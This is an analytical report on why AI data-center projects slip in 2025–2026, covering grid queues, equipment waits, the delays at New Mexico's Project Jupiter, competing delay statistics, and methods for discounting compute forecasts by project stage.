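Most of the capacity in the queue for power plants never gets built. Only about 13 percent of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024, according to the laboratory. Requests in the queue for large users are probably at least as speculative.

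### Why queue totals mislead

In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts. Texas's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Serving every request on top of that peak would take almost six times as much power.

Many of these requests are duplicates. A developer that wants one site can apply for several and build wherever it gets power first. If it asks five utilities for 300 megawatts each, their queues grow by a total of 1,500 megawatts, although the developer will build only one 300-megawatt data center. Some landowners also apply without a customer, because land with a place in a queue is worth more.

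Data centers account for over 87 percent of the Texas queue, or about 357 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of that to be phantom demand, which leaves roughly 46 gigawatts that look real. Even 46 gigawatts is more than half of the state's record demand, so it is not an estimate of what Texas will connect in the next few years.

Texas Senate Bill 6 now requires large users to prove that they control their site, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, pay at least $100,000 for the study and accept supply cuts during emergencies. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings have slowed. The fee probably had little effect, because a 300-megawatt data center costs $3 billion at about $10 million per megawatt, and $100,000 is about 0.003 percent of that. Proof of site control is a stronger filter because a developer needs a separate piece of land for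 every duplicate request.

Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* counts about 600 gigawatts of proposed US projects that still need a source of power, and 183 gigawatts with signed construction or supply agreements. The signed figure is much more useful, but it equals about a quarter of the country's peak demand, and some of the signed projects will also shrink, slip or be cancelled.

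### New rules for large users

Grid operators traditionally served applicants in order of arrival, which rewarded early applications, even those with vague plans. Several have switched to "first-ready, first-served", which favors projects that are ready to start building. Britain introduced this rule in 2025, and Germany and Texas followed in 2026. Where it applies, applying early helps less than it used to, and a project without land or permits may lose its place.

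Other places have gone further. Since January 2026, the Netherlands has ranked applicants by social importance, putting housing, hospitals, schools and defense first. Song and colleagues report that the Dutch, Danish and Albertan grid operators have paused all new applications. Ireland ended its own pause in December 2025 but now requires new data centers above a modest size to have generation on site or nearby.

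In the United States, utilities and states have set most of the terms for connecting large users to the grid, but the federal government is now more involved. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for users above 20 megawatts that connect to the transmission grid. In December FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia, to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. In January 2026 PJM published plans to connect users faster if they bring their own generation. It also plans to let other users connect before grid upgrades are finished if they accept that PJM may cut their supply.

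A forecaster can treat this last option, a flexible connection, as nearly equal to a firm one, because the loss of computing would be tiny. An analysis cited by Song and colleagues found that the US grid could take 76 gigawatts of new load, about a tenth of its peak demand, if the new users could cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, which is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. The calculation ignores bottlenecks on particular lines, so the grid could probably take less than 76 gigawatts.

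### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

A utility or developer can have every approval and still wait for equipment. Average waits for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Song and colleagues cite. Generation step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output, take more than three years on average, according to Business Report. A data center that only draws power from the grid doesn't need one, but a developer building its own plant may. Switchgear, which routes power and cuts it off when something fails, usually takes one to two years.

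Large gas turbines are harder to get. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, had orders and reservations into 2029. A buyer who starts looking in late 2026 will probably get delivery around 2030. Smaller turbines and piston engines arrive sooner, so many data centers use dozens of them, even though they tend to burn more gas per unit of electricity.

These waits start when the equipment is ordered, so they don't delay a company that ordered early. The largest cloud companies buy transformers and switchgear in bulk and send them to whichever site is ready. A smaller developer usually waits the full time. If it ordered a transformer in January 2026 and the wait is three years, the site won't have it before 2029, however quickly the building goes up.

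### What on-site power depends on

On-site generation can save years. The Abilene campus started on its own turbines, and xAI started its first Colossus cluster partly on rented ones, before it had an air permit for them. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which local groups disputed. Few developers can count on a similar exemption, especially for a permanent plant.

An on-site plant needs generating equipment, an air permit and fuel. Developers can pursue all three at once, so the power arrives when the last of them is ready. An announced deal for turbines or fuel cells covers only the equipment.

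### Project Jupiter: three requirements, all late

Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how this can go wrong. STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing it, Oracle will rent it and OpenAI will use it. The campus is planned to have about 2.5 gigawatts, all generated on site. In an announcement from STACK, BorderPlex's chairman said the on-site plant would help the campus get power sooner.

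The developers first planned two gas-fired plants and applied for air permits in November 2025. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year faces a longer review. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides, so a single plant with the same total would have been far over the threshold. But New Mexico's Environment Department calculated that the two plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The developers also hadn't secured the turbines. One application listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase".

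In March 2026, after receiving more than 7,000 comments, the department ordered a public hearing and moved its decision from April to July. *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026) shows that Oracle was still defending the gas plants at the start of March. Eight weeks later, Oracle (2026) announced that it would replace them with up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy.

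Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. They would emit only about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and Bloom can deliver small orders within months. But switching to them required a new permit application, and they still need a new 17-mile pipeline, which can carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. At 50 percent efficiency, that is enough gas for about 2.4 gigawatts, so the campus would need almost all of the pipeline's capacity to run at full power.

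Transwestern, the pipeline company, had agreed to deliver gas by August 15, 2026. It applied to FERC in January under a fast procedure for smaller projects. In March, the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, FERC staff objected because the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. Transwestern missed the deadline for resolving the objection, and in May FERC opened a full review. Transwestern then told FERC under oath that it had no workable alternative route.

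On June 10 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. By then Knuhtsen and colleagues, who had followed the FERC filings, had moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029.

The commissioner refused the route again in July. Oracle said the project was still on schedule (Oladimeji, 2026, *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*). A month later, Transwestern told FERC that the pipeline would enter service on February 1, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In this case the supplier's filings were a better guide than the tenant's statements, probably because Transwestern had to give regulators a specific date.

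The air permit was also held up. The state's supreme court halted the permit process in August and let it resume in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In October, emails showed that independent modeling had found more pollution than the developers predicted, according to Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). Oracle responded with a design that would cut the permitted emissions by about 35 percent. In early November the state and the developers jointly asked to postpone the permit hearing. This was the developers' first request for more time, according to Gentin (2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

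| Requirement | First date | Latest news |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | April 2026, for the turbines | Fuel-cell permit pending, delay of the hearing requested in November 2026 |
| On-site plant | Running in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Construction not started by mid-October 2026 |
| Pipeline | August 15, 2026 | February 1, 2027, with the state-land crossing refused twice |

The first half of 2027 is no longer realistic, because even if the state grants the permit early that year, the developers still have to build the plant and Transwestern has to build the pipeline. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*, reports that the state's attorney general wants FERC to study the data center's emissions as well as the pipeline's. If FERC or a court agrees, the review will take longer.

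The 2029 estimate may also be too pessimistic. Since SemiAnalysis made it, FERC has completed an environmental assessment, and the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) has finished reviewing the route across federal land under emergency procedures. The disputed state land covers only 0.6 miles of the route. A new land commissioner takes office in January 2027, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a pipeline company with a FERC certificate can take the land it needs, even from a state. If the permit and the certificate both arrive by mid-2027 and construction takes six to nine months, the first large block of power would arrive in early 2028. Mid-2028 is a reasonable central estimate, but another year's delay would not be surprising.

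Oracle may be able to start a small part of the campus earlier by trucking in gas. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, reports that the company is considering this, as it has done for over a year at a data center in Salt Lake City. A tanker of liquefied gas carries about 850 dekatherms, so supplying 100 megawatts of fuel cells would take about 20 tankers a day, which is practical. Replacing the whole pipeline would take about 470 a day, or one every three minutes. The plant would still need an air permit. If the state approves it by the spring, a forecaster could allow for perhaps 100 megawatts in late 2027.

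Cleanview dates the start of construction to September 2025, and the public schedule had the plant running at the end of 2026. If first power arrives in mid-2028, the plant would be about a year and a half late, with a slip ratio of about 2.2 counted from the start of construction. Cleanview also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the full campus will be complete by the end of 2028, which would leave only about six months to go from the first large block of power to 2.2 gigawatts.

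### Finished buildings without power

By November 2026, some of Project Jupiter's buildings were up but had no electricity. Other data centers have waited much longer. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that two in Santa Clara, California, one owned by Digital Realty and the other by STACK, stood empty because the city's utility couldn't supply them. Each was designed for about 48 megawatts. Digital Realty had applied to build its site in 2019. The utility was spending $450 million on upgrades that it expected to finish in 2028.

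The same shortage can leave chips idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in, because it didn't have enough powered buildings close to where it needed them. So chip shipments are an unreliable measure of running compute when power is scarce.

A building without power can look finished from above, so a forecaster should also check the substation and the utility's upgrade schedule. Once power arrives, a hall that already has cooling should be running within months.

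## How often data-center promises slip

A little over a third of the large data centers due in 2025 opened late or had their opening dates moved. Projects that exist only as announcements do much worse, and probably just a quarter to a third of their planned power capacity will ever be built. Published counts often mix the two groups, so estimates of the share running late in 2026 range from a few percent to about half.

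### The competing counts

The most quoted count comes from Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts announced worldwide since 2024. SynMax, a satellite-imagery firm, gave its estimate to the Financial Times in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* summarizes that estimate. In October the Financial Times published a count by RegLayer, a regulatory-data firm. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reports that count.

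Two other firms track local opposition to data centers. Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) report figures from Data Center Watch, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports figures from Relae. SemiAnalysis disputes the more pessimistic estimates.

| Firm and date | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | 110 large projects due in 2025, worldwide | Missed or moved dates | 26% late, another 10% moved |
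| Sightline, February 2026 | 16 GW in about 140 projects due in 2026, worldwide | Forecast of capacity not open by the end of the year | 30 to 50% |
| SynMax, April 2026 | US projects due in 2026 | Construction too slow for the promised date | almost 40% at risk |
| Data Center Watch, first half of 2026 | US projects facing local opposition | Delayed, blocked or canceled | at least 75 in the first quarter, 45 in the second |
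| RegLayer, October 2026 | Large US projects | Delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026 | at least 47 |
| Relae, third quarter of 2026 | US projects | Canceled after community pushback | 16, against 7 a year earlier |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | North American sites in its own model | Six-month change in its forecast for the end of 2026 | about 1% for big companies' own sites, under 5% for leased ones |

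RegLayer, Data Center Watch and Relae count troubled projects without saying how many projects were at risk of trouble, so their figures can't be turned into rates. Most of these projects were also far from opening. Of the 16 cancelled projects in Relae's count, local governments formally refused seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. A project that still needs zoning approval in the autumn of 2026 would not have run computers that year anyway. News coverage can also confuse late projects with cancelled ones. Christian (2026) wrote in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* that RegLayer's 47 projects had "fallen through", although some of them are only late.

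### Projects or capacity in Sightline's figures

Sightline has described its 26 percent delay figure for 2025 both as a share of expected capacity and as a share of projects. Its March announcement and *Data center outlook*, by its analyst Wang (2026), refer to expected capacity. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline as writing that 110 projects were due and 26 percent of them were late. Latitude Media, which interviewed Wang, also gives the figure as a share of 110 projects.

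The 26 percent probably refers to the number of projects, since 29 of 110 projects is 26 percent and, even in the announcement, the further 10 percent refers to projects. Together, about 40 of the 110 missed or moved their dates. The share of capacity may be lower, because Wang found that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. Experienced developers were late too. Of the almost 5 gigawatts QTS had announced since January 2024, about a quarter was due to open by the end of 2025 but missed that date and was still under construction.

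Sightline's forecast for 2026 implies growth even with the delays. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts is late, 8 to 11 gigawatts still opens, which is between a third and almost 90 percent more than the nearly 6 gigawatts Axios reports for 2025. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025's record.

The forecast also fits poorly with Sightline's other figures. In February, Sightline could find construction under way on only 5 of the 16 gigawatts. Even its worst case of 8 gigawatts would require sites with no visible work to deliver another 3 within ten months, yet Sightline puts the typical build time at 12 to 18 months. Either the forecast was too optimistic or Sightline had missed a lot of construction.

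*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same range in July, attributing it to a firm called Currence. All the main figures match Sightline's, including the count of 777 sites, so this is almost certainly the February count again and adds no new evidence.

### What SynMax and Jefferies measured

SynMax's 40 percent is also a forecast, since most of the dates hadn't passed in April. The firm records when crews clear the land and when the first structure goes up, then estimates an opening date from how long earlier projects took. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* stresses that the company uses no permits or interviews, so the permits and interviews in the April story probably came from the newspaper's own reporting. Wallstreetcn's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* (2026) reports that SynMax expected important Microsoft and OpenAI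 projects to slip by more than three months.

SynMax also found that 60 percent of the projects due in 2027 had not started construction by April 2026, though much of that is normal. The first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle took 16 months from land clearing to operation. At that pace, a project due after mid-August 2027 did not need to start by mid-April 2026. If due dates are spread evenly over 2027, about 38 percent of projects are due after mid-August, so about 22 percent of the year's projects were already behind. The true figure is probably lower, because due dates tend to bunch at the end of the year.

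In June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) gave a more mixed account. It describes several projects as ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, but also a cluster of about 4.5 gigawatts that companies had put off to late 2027. The $3 billion is a cumulative loss through the end of 2027. SynMax assumes quarterly revenue per megawatt of $3.5 million for the largest cloud companies and $0.57 million for landlords. The loss therefore equals about 860 megawatts running one quarter late if the cloud companies bear all of it, or about 5.3 gigawatts if landlords do. Both amounts of capacity are modest compared with the more than 50 gigawatts that listed companies have announced for the US by 2030.

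The bank Jefferies estimates that 8.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity became operational in 2025 against demand for 21.1, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. Demand is what customers wanted, and nobody had promised to build all of it by then, so the ratio of 42 percent is not a delivery rate. Jefferies' 8.9 gigawatts is about 50 percent more than Sightline's total for the same year, probably because Sightline leaves out smaller sites and those announced before 2024.

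### The Oxford and Marex table

Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026), in *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, argue that delivered capacity runs several years behind announced capacity. Two of them work at Oxford and the third at Marex, the financial company that funds the research. Their main evidence is a table in which delivered capacity is 38 to 70 percent of what was expected.

| Market | Expected | Delivered | Ratio | Problem |
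|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2024 | over 3,000 MW | 1,749 MW | 58% | "Expected" means under construction |
| Five large European markets, 2024 | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% | Deliveries for three quarters only |
| Europe, 2024–2025 | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% | The two figures seem to be for different years |
| Asia-Pacific, 2024 | 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% | A six-year projection divided by six |

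The North American comparison would give the same ratio, 58 percent, even if every project were on time. If a market always has 3,000 megawatts under construction and each project finishes on a normal schedule of 1.7 years, it delivers about 1,750 megawatts a year, which is 58 percent of the amount under construction.

For the five European markets (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin), the forecast covers the whole year. If fourth-quarter deliveries matched the average of the first three quarters, the year's total would be 325 megawatts, or 70 percent of the forecast. The source for the wider European row is a February 2025 news story about an expected record that year, so 937 megawatts is probably the forecast for 2025 and 655 megawatts is probably the capacity that opened in 2024. If so, the property firm CBRE expected growth of 43 percent, and the row doesn't show a shortfall.

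The Asia-Pacific figure comes from a projection that capacity will grow from 32 gigawatts to 57 by 2030. Dividing the increase equally among the years overstates growth in the early years. Steady percentage growth would be about 10 percent a year, or 3.2 gigawatts in the first year, which raises the ratio of delivered to projected capacity from 38 to 50 percent. That ratio is still uncertain because the delivered figure comes from a different property firm, which may not count the same sites.

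Ansar and colleagues call these snapshots illustrative, and they may well be right that announcements run far ahead of construction. But forecasters can't use 38 to 70 percent as a base rate for promises, because none of the four rows comes from tracking a set of promised projects to find out what became of them.

### SemiAnalysis's reply

In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues responded to the pessimistic counts of late projects by arguing that most of those projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. APR Energy, for example, announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for customers and partners. SemiAnalysis puts speculative projects like this in 2028 or later, so its forecast for 2026 doesn't change when they miss that year. It reviews each site in its model many times a year, and over six months its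 forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had barely moved.

Their best argument is that canceling such a project reduces supply very little. A speculative developer hasn't ordered transformers or switchgear. If a developer that has ordered them drops out, the manufacturer gives its place in a queue of three or four years to the next buyer, and the equipment goes to another site. Large companies also hold land in many places, so when a county opposes a project, they often withdraw quietly and build elsewhere. A list of canceled sites will therefore overstate the capacity lost, since some of that capacity moves to projects with other names.

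They found the same pattern in the moratoriums. Legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to freeze data-center construction by April 2026, but the places affected had almost nothing under way. Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. New York has since imposed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. The pause can't delay sites that already have their permits, but it could reduce openings toward the end of the decade.

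SemiAnalysis has also made some forecasts that outsiders can check. It spotted the delay at Core Scientific's Denton campus before CoreWeave reported it. It later predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts active at the end of 2026, and CoreWeave already had 1.5 by the middle of that year.

Still, a 1 percent change in a forecast doesn't measure how late projects are. SemiAnalysis had already allowed for the delays it expected, so its revisions reflect only surprises. Early and late projects can also cancel out in the total, and Project Jupiter's slip from 2027 to 2029 doesn't affect a figure for the end of 2026. The forecast is hard to score because the article gives no public total for it.

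SynMax, SemiAnalysis and Sightline all have a commercial interest here, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. SynMax sells delay data, so it gains when delays seem common and hard to see. It advertised the April findings as something its clients already knew. SemiAnalysis sells a rival model, so it gains when free estimates look careless, and its article dismisses cheaper models as "vibe-coded". Sightline sells its project database.

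### The same year with two shortfalls

Most of the dispute is about the denominator. Suppose developers have announced 20 gigawatts for a given year, 10 of them are under construction when it begins, and 9 open on time. Then

shortfall against announcements = 1 − 9/20 = 55 percent

shortfall against construction = 1 − 9/10 = 10 percent

A forecaster can discount announced capacity by 55 percent or capacity under construction by 10 percent and reach the same total. With 20 gigawatts announced and 10 under construction, both methods give 9 gigawatts. Swapping the discounts gives the wrong total. A 55 percent discount on the capacity under construction gives 4.5 gigawatts, and a 10 percent discount on the announced capacity gives 18.

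Even "under construction" has no agreed meaning. In mid-2026, CBRE, a property firm, counted 7.5 gigawatts in North America's eight main markets. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports 66 gigawatts across the continent, a figure from JLL, another property firm. JLL's figure includes 28 gigawatts that companies are building for themselves, and more than three-quarters of all capacity under development is outside the traditional markets.

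These figures support SemiAnalysis's complaint that Sightline had missed a lot of construction. SemiAnalysis counts more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies' own sites alone. Part of the gap exists because Sightline's 5 gigawatts covers only sites due in 2026. But Futurism's *Cancel Culture* cites Sightline's figure of 6.3 gigawatts under construction in the US for 2027, out of 21.5 announced. That makes about 11 gigawatts for the two years, still far below JLL's 66. Some of JLL's capacity won't open until 2028 or later, and JLL made its count half a year after Sightline did, but those differences probably don't explain a factor of six.

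### What 2026 has delivered so far

Full-year totals for 2026 will come out in early 2027, so any score for the forecasts is provisional. JLL reports that developers completed over 2 gigawatts in the Dallas area and 1.7 gigawatts in Austin and San Antonio in the first half of 2026. Together, these markets added about 3.7 gigawatts in six months, while Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts worldwide for all of 2025. The two firms count differently, but 2026 has very likely set a record, as Wang predicted.

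The 25 gigawatts of "absorption" that JLL reported for the first half must consist largely of leases on unfinished space, since most tenants who sign now are contracting for space in 2028. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much capacity was delivered.

Another figure to treat with care is the 124 percent rise in operating US projects between March and August 2026 in Construction Dive's analysis of Cleanview data. The country can't have more than doubled its data centers in five months. The two counts came from different versions of the data, and the later version probably included sites that were already running in March but hadn't been listed.

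On this evidence, Sightline's 5 gigawatts under construction was not a ceiling on what would open in 2026. Its range of 30 to 50 percent late could still be right for the 140 projects on its list, but only checking them can settle that. SynMax was right that Abilene would be the only one of OpenAI's large Texas campuses to finish in 2026, if Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings holds. The largest sites were generally late, since all five that Epoch AI expected to pass a gigawatt during the year missed its forecast months. SemiAnalysis's claim that the serious projects were mostly on schedule fits the strong deliveries in Texas, but its year-end figure wouldn't show a slip of a few months within the year.

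### Base rates by stage

A project's stage matters more than which firm's average a forecaster uses. A project is speculative if it has been announced but has no secured land, power or customer. It is contracted if it has a customer and a definite source of power but hasn't started construction.

The best evidence on announcements is Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which covers 250 proposals of more than 100 megawatts made between 2021 and 2024. By January 2026, 12 percent had an early phase running and 37 percent were moving forward. Another 48 percent were stalled, late or uncertain, and developers had canceled 3 percent. The share with a phase running will rise, because about 70 percent of the power in the sample was announced only in 2024.

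Uptime expects half of the proposals to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, and concludes that 25 percent of the planned power will be used. This counts campuses that fall short as adding nothing. If those campuses averaged half of their planned power, the total would be 37.5 percent. Other estimates are in the same range. Analysts at Bernstein consider about 35 percent of planned facilities feasible, according to Christian, and CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie figure that 33 percent of 241 disclosed gigawatts is under active development. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the Uptime and Bernstein figures are judgments about the future, while Wood Mackenzie's describes what developers are working on now.

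Sightline's 2025 count is the most useful for projects under construction, because most sites due that year must have been well under way. About 64 percent kept their dates. At the large sites with known histories, the usual slip was about four or five months. Few projects are cancelled at this stage. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations among its 777 sites by February 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think local opposition rarely stops a funded project once work has begun.

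CBRE's figures give a rough check that doesn't depend on promised dates. Its main markets had about 6.35 gigawatts under construction at the end of 2024 and added about 4 gigawatts over the next 18 months. So at most 63 percent of that capacity opened in that time, and less if some of the new capacity came from projects started later. A forecast that assumes everything now under construction will be running within a year will be much too early.

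| Stage | Share of promised power eventually built | Share open by the promised date | Usual slip if built | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 25 to 35% | under 5% | a year or more | Fair on the share built, poor on timing |
| Contracted, not started | 60 to 80% | 30 to 50% | 6 to 12 months | Mostly judgment |
| Under construction | 90 to 95% | 65 to 75% | 3 to 6 months | One worldwide count and a few large sites |

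The middle row is the weakest because its numbers are a guess between the other two rows and aren't based on a count of contracted projects followed to completion. A contract also gives less assurance of delivery than it seems to. 정 describes a $45 billion deal between Anthropic and the British company Nscale that Anthropic may be able to cancel if Nscale can't finance its West Virginia site or misses the handover deadline.

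Records of sites under construction are also incomplete. In March 2026, Cleanview's data still included 37 US projects of unknown status that were due to open in 2025. If most of those are unfinished, the true rate of delay is higher than Sightline's count suggests. Epoch AI's list of the largest AI sites can't fill this gap. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), the list had 76 sites operating and 20 under construction in November 2026, with no category for failed sites.

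## How to adjust a compute projection for slips

A compute projection usually needs a large discount for delays if it adds up what companies have promised, but it usually needs none if it extends a record of what they have delivered.

### Trend or sum of promises

OpenAI has disclosed that it was using 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this amounted to a fourfold increase in compute each year. Some of those data centers probably opened late. If the data centers typically opened four months late, these figures already lag OpenAI's plans by four months, and so will any forecast that extends them. Delaying the forecast by another four months would count the same delays twice and, with compute quadrupling every year, make it 37 percent too low.

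The record for compute at a single site offers a small test of whether to cut a trend to allow for delays. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that this record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Extending that trend to the end of November gives about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. By then the largest site, Colossus 2, had 1.475 million, according to Epoch AI. Cutting the trend by a third would have given less than a million. The unadjusted trend came close to the reported figure, but one site over five months is weak evidence.

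A trend needs adjusting if slips are getting longer. A slip that stays at six months doesn't change the growth rate. But if the slip lengthens by a month every year, only eleven months of planned growth happen each calendar year, and growth of 2.2 times a year falls to about 2.06.

Some projections combine the two methods. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, bases its world total on past growth and limits in chip supply. In that projection, growth slows from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, so a further discount for late data centers would probably count some constraints twice. But its European total adds up known and announced data centers and assumes that most will be built. That total rises from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. If the 19 gigawatts of growth were all speculative, the base rate of 25 to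 35 percent would reduce the 2031 total to only 7 to 9 gigawatts. Some of the projects are surely further along than that, so the right figure is probably higher.

Europe 2031 also points out that its list leaves out projects that nobody has announced yet. Any forecast that adds up announced projects has this gap, and the gap grows for later years. Almost all large sites due within a year are already visibly under construction, but many of the sites that will open in 2030 haven't even been planned. Adding up announced projects is therefore most useful for the next year or two, and extrapolating a trend is better after that.

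Some forecasters have already discounted their projections for delays. The International Energy Agency barely changed its central projection for data-center electricity between 2025 and 2026, although the pipeline of projects had surged. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Discounting that projection again for late data centers would count the delays twice.

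### Discounting promises by stage

When a projection adds up promised capacity, the forecaster sorts that capacity by stage and applies the base rates for each stage. Suppose developers have promised 24 gigawatts by a certain date. For the shares that open on time and that are ever built, the table uses the middle of each range. The shares open at dates in between are rough guesses based on the usual slips.

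| Stage | Promised | Open on time | Open 6 months later | Open 12 months later | Ever built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 10 GW | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Contracted, not started | 6 GW | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Speculative | 8 GW | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Total | 24 GW | 9.6 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 15.9 |

Of the 24 gigawatts promised, 40 percent is open by the promised date and 58 percent a year later. Speculative projects make up a third of the promises but hardly affect the first-year result. Applying the 70 percent rate for sites under construction to all 24 gigawatts would give about 17 gigawatts on time, which is more than developers will ever build.

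Each year's total has to include late projects from earlier years. If 2 gigawatts promised for last year are now due to open this year, a list of this year's original promises won't include them, so they have to be added. Some lists give late projects a new date, and adding those projects separately would count them twice.

Lists also differ in what they cover. Epoch AI's tracker covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Multiplying its total by about 2.3 gives a world estimate, but this relies on the doubtful assumption that smaller sites are growing as fast as big ones. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the tracker includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so the discount for speculative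 projects doesn't apply. The tracker's dates already include time for fitting out the buildings, so they need a smaller allowance for slips than a developer's own dates.

### From gigawatts to compute

The next step is to convert the discounted gigawatts into compute. For promises stated as facility power, the forecaster first divides by an overhead factor. Epoch AI uses a default of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

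The compute in a gigawatt of IT power depends on the chips. The table is based on the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data at the end of November 2026.

| Site | IT power | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1.02 million | 1.24 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 0.77 million | 1.21 million |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | 1.18 million |
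| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 0.77 million | 1.14 million |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | 0.79 million |

New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than the Nvidia GPUs at Abilene, so a one-gigawatt slip at Abilene delays about 1.6 times as much compute as one at New Carlisle. The estimate of Abilene's compute is fairly solid because Crusoe disclosed, as Epoch AI notes, that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the eight buildings hold the equivalent of about a million H100s.

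These ratios are too high for a whole fleet, which includes older chips. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025, up from about 0.5 million two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes converting each year's new megawatts into compute using the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year, allowing for some lag before installation. A forecaster can do the same and apply the newest ratio only to new capacity. A site that slips far enough may also open with newer chips than planned, which makes up for part of the compute lost to the delay.

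### Why a cluster is later than its parts

A cluster can't start until its chips, building and power are all ready. If each has a 70 percent chance of being on time, and the three are independent, the chance that all are on time is 0.7³, or 34 percent.

The expected delay grows too. Suppose each input has a 70 percent chance of being on time, a 20 percent chance of being three months late and a 10 percent chance of being nine months late. Its average delay is 1.5 months. All three inputs arrive within three months of the date with probability 0.9³, or 73 percent, so the cluster has these chances:

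- on time: 34 percent
- three months late: 73 − 34 = 39 percent
- nine months late: 27 percent

The cluster's average delay is about 3.6 months, more than twice that of any one input.

This calculation applies only to estimates for separate inputs. The base rates for sites under construction come from the opening dates of whole sites, so they already reflect late power and buildings. Cubing a 70 percent rate for whole sites would count the same delays twice. If a site has a 70 percent chance of opening on time and depends on three equally risky inputs, each input must have about an 89 percent chance of being on time.

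Delays to different inputs also tend to be correlated. For example, a shortage of electricians can delay both the building and its power supply. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a shortage that delays all three inputs, and otherwise each independently has an 87.5 percent chance of being on time. Each input still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three are on time is 54 percent, rather than the 34 percent for independent inputs.

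Shared causes therefore help a single cluster, but they make the total for many clusters less certain. With twenty equal and independent sites, each 70 percent likely to open on time, the share on time will usually be between 50 and 90 percent. If one shortage can delay all twenty, the average can still be 70 percent, but in one year out of five no site opens on time. Calculating the total both with and without the shortage is better than publishing only the average.

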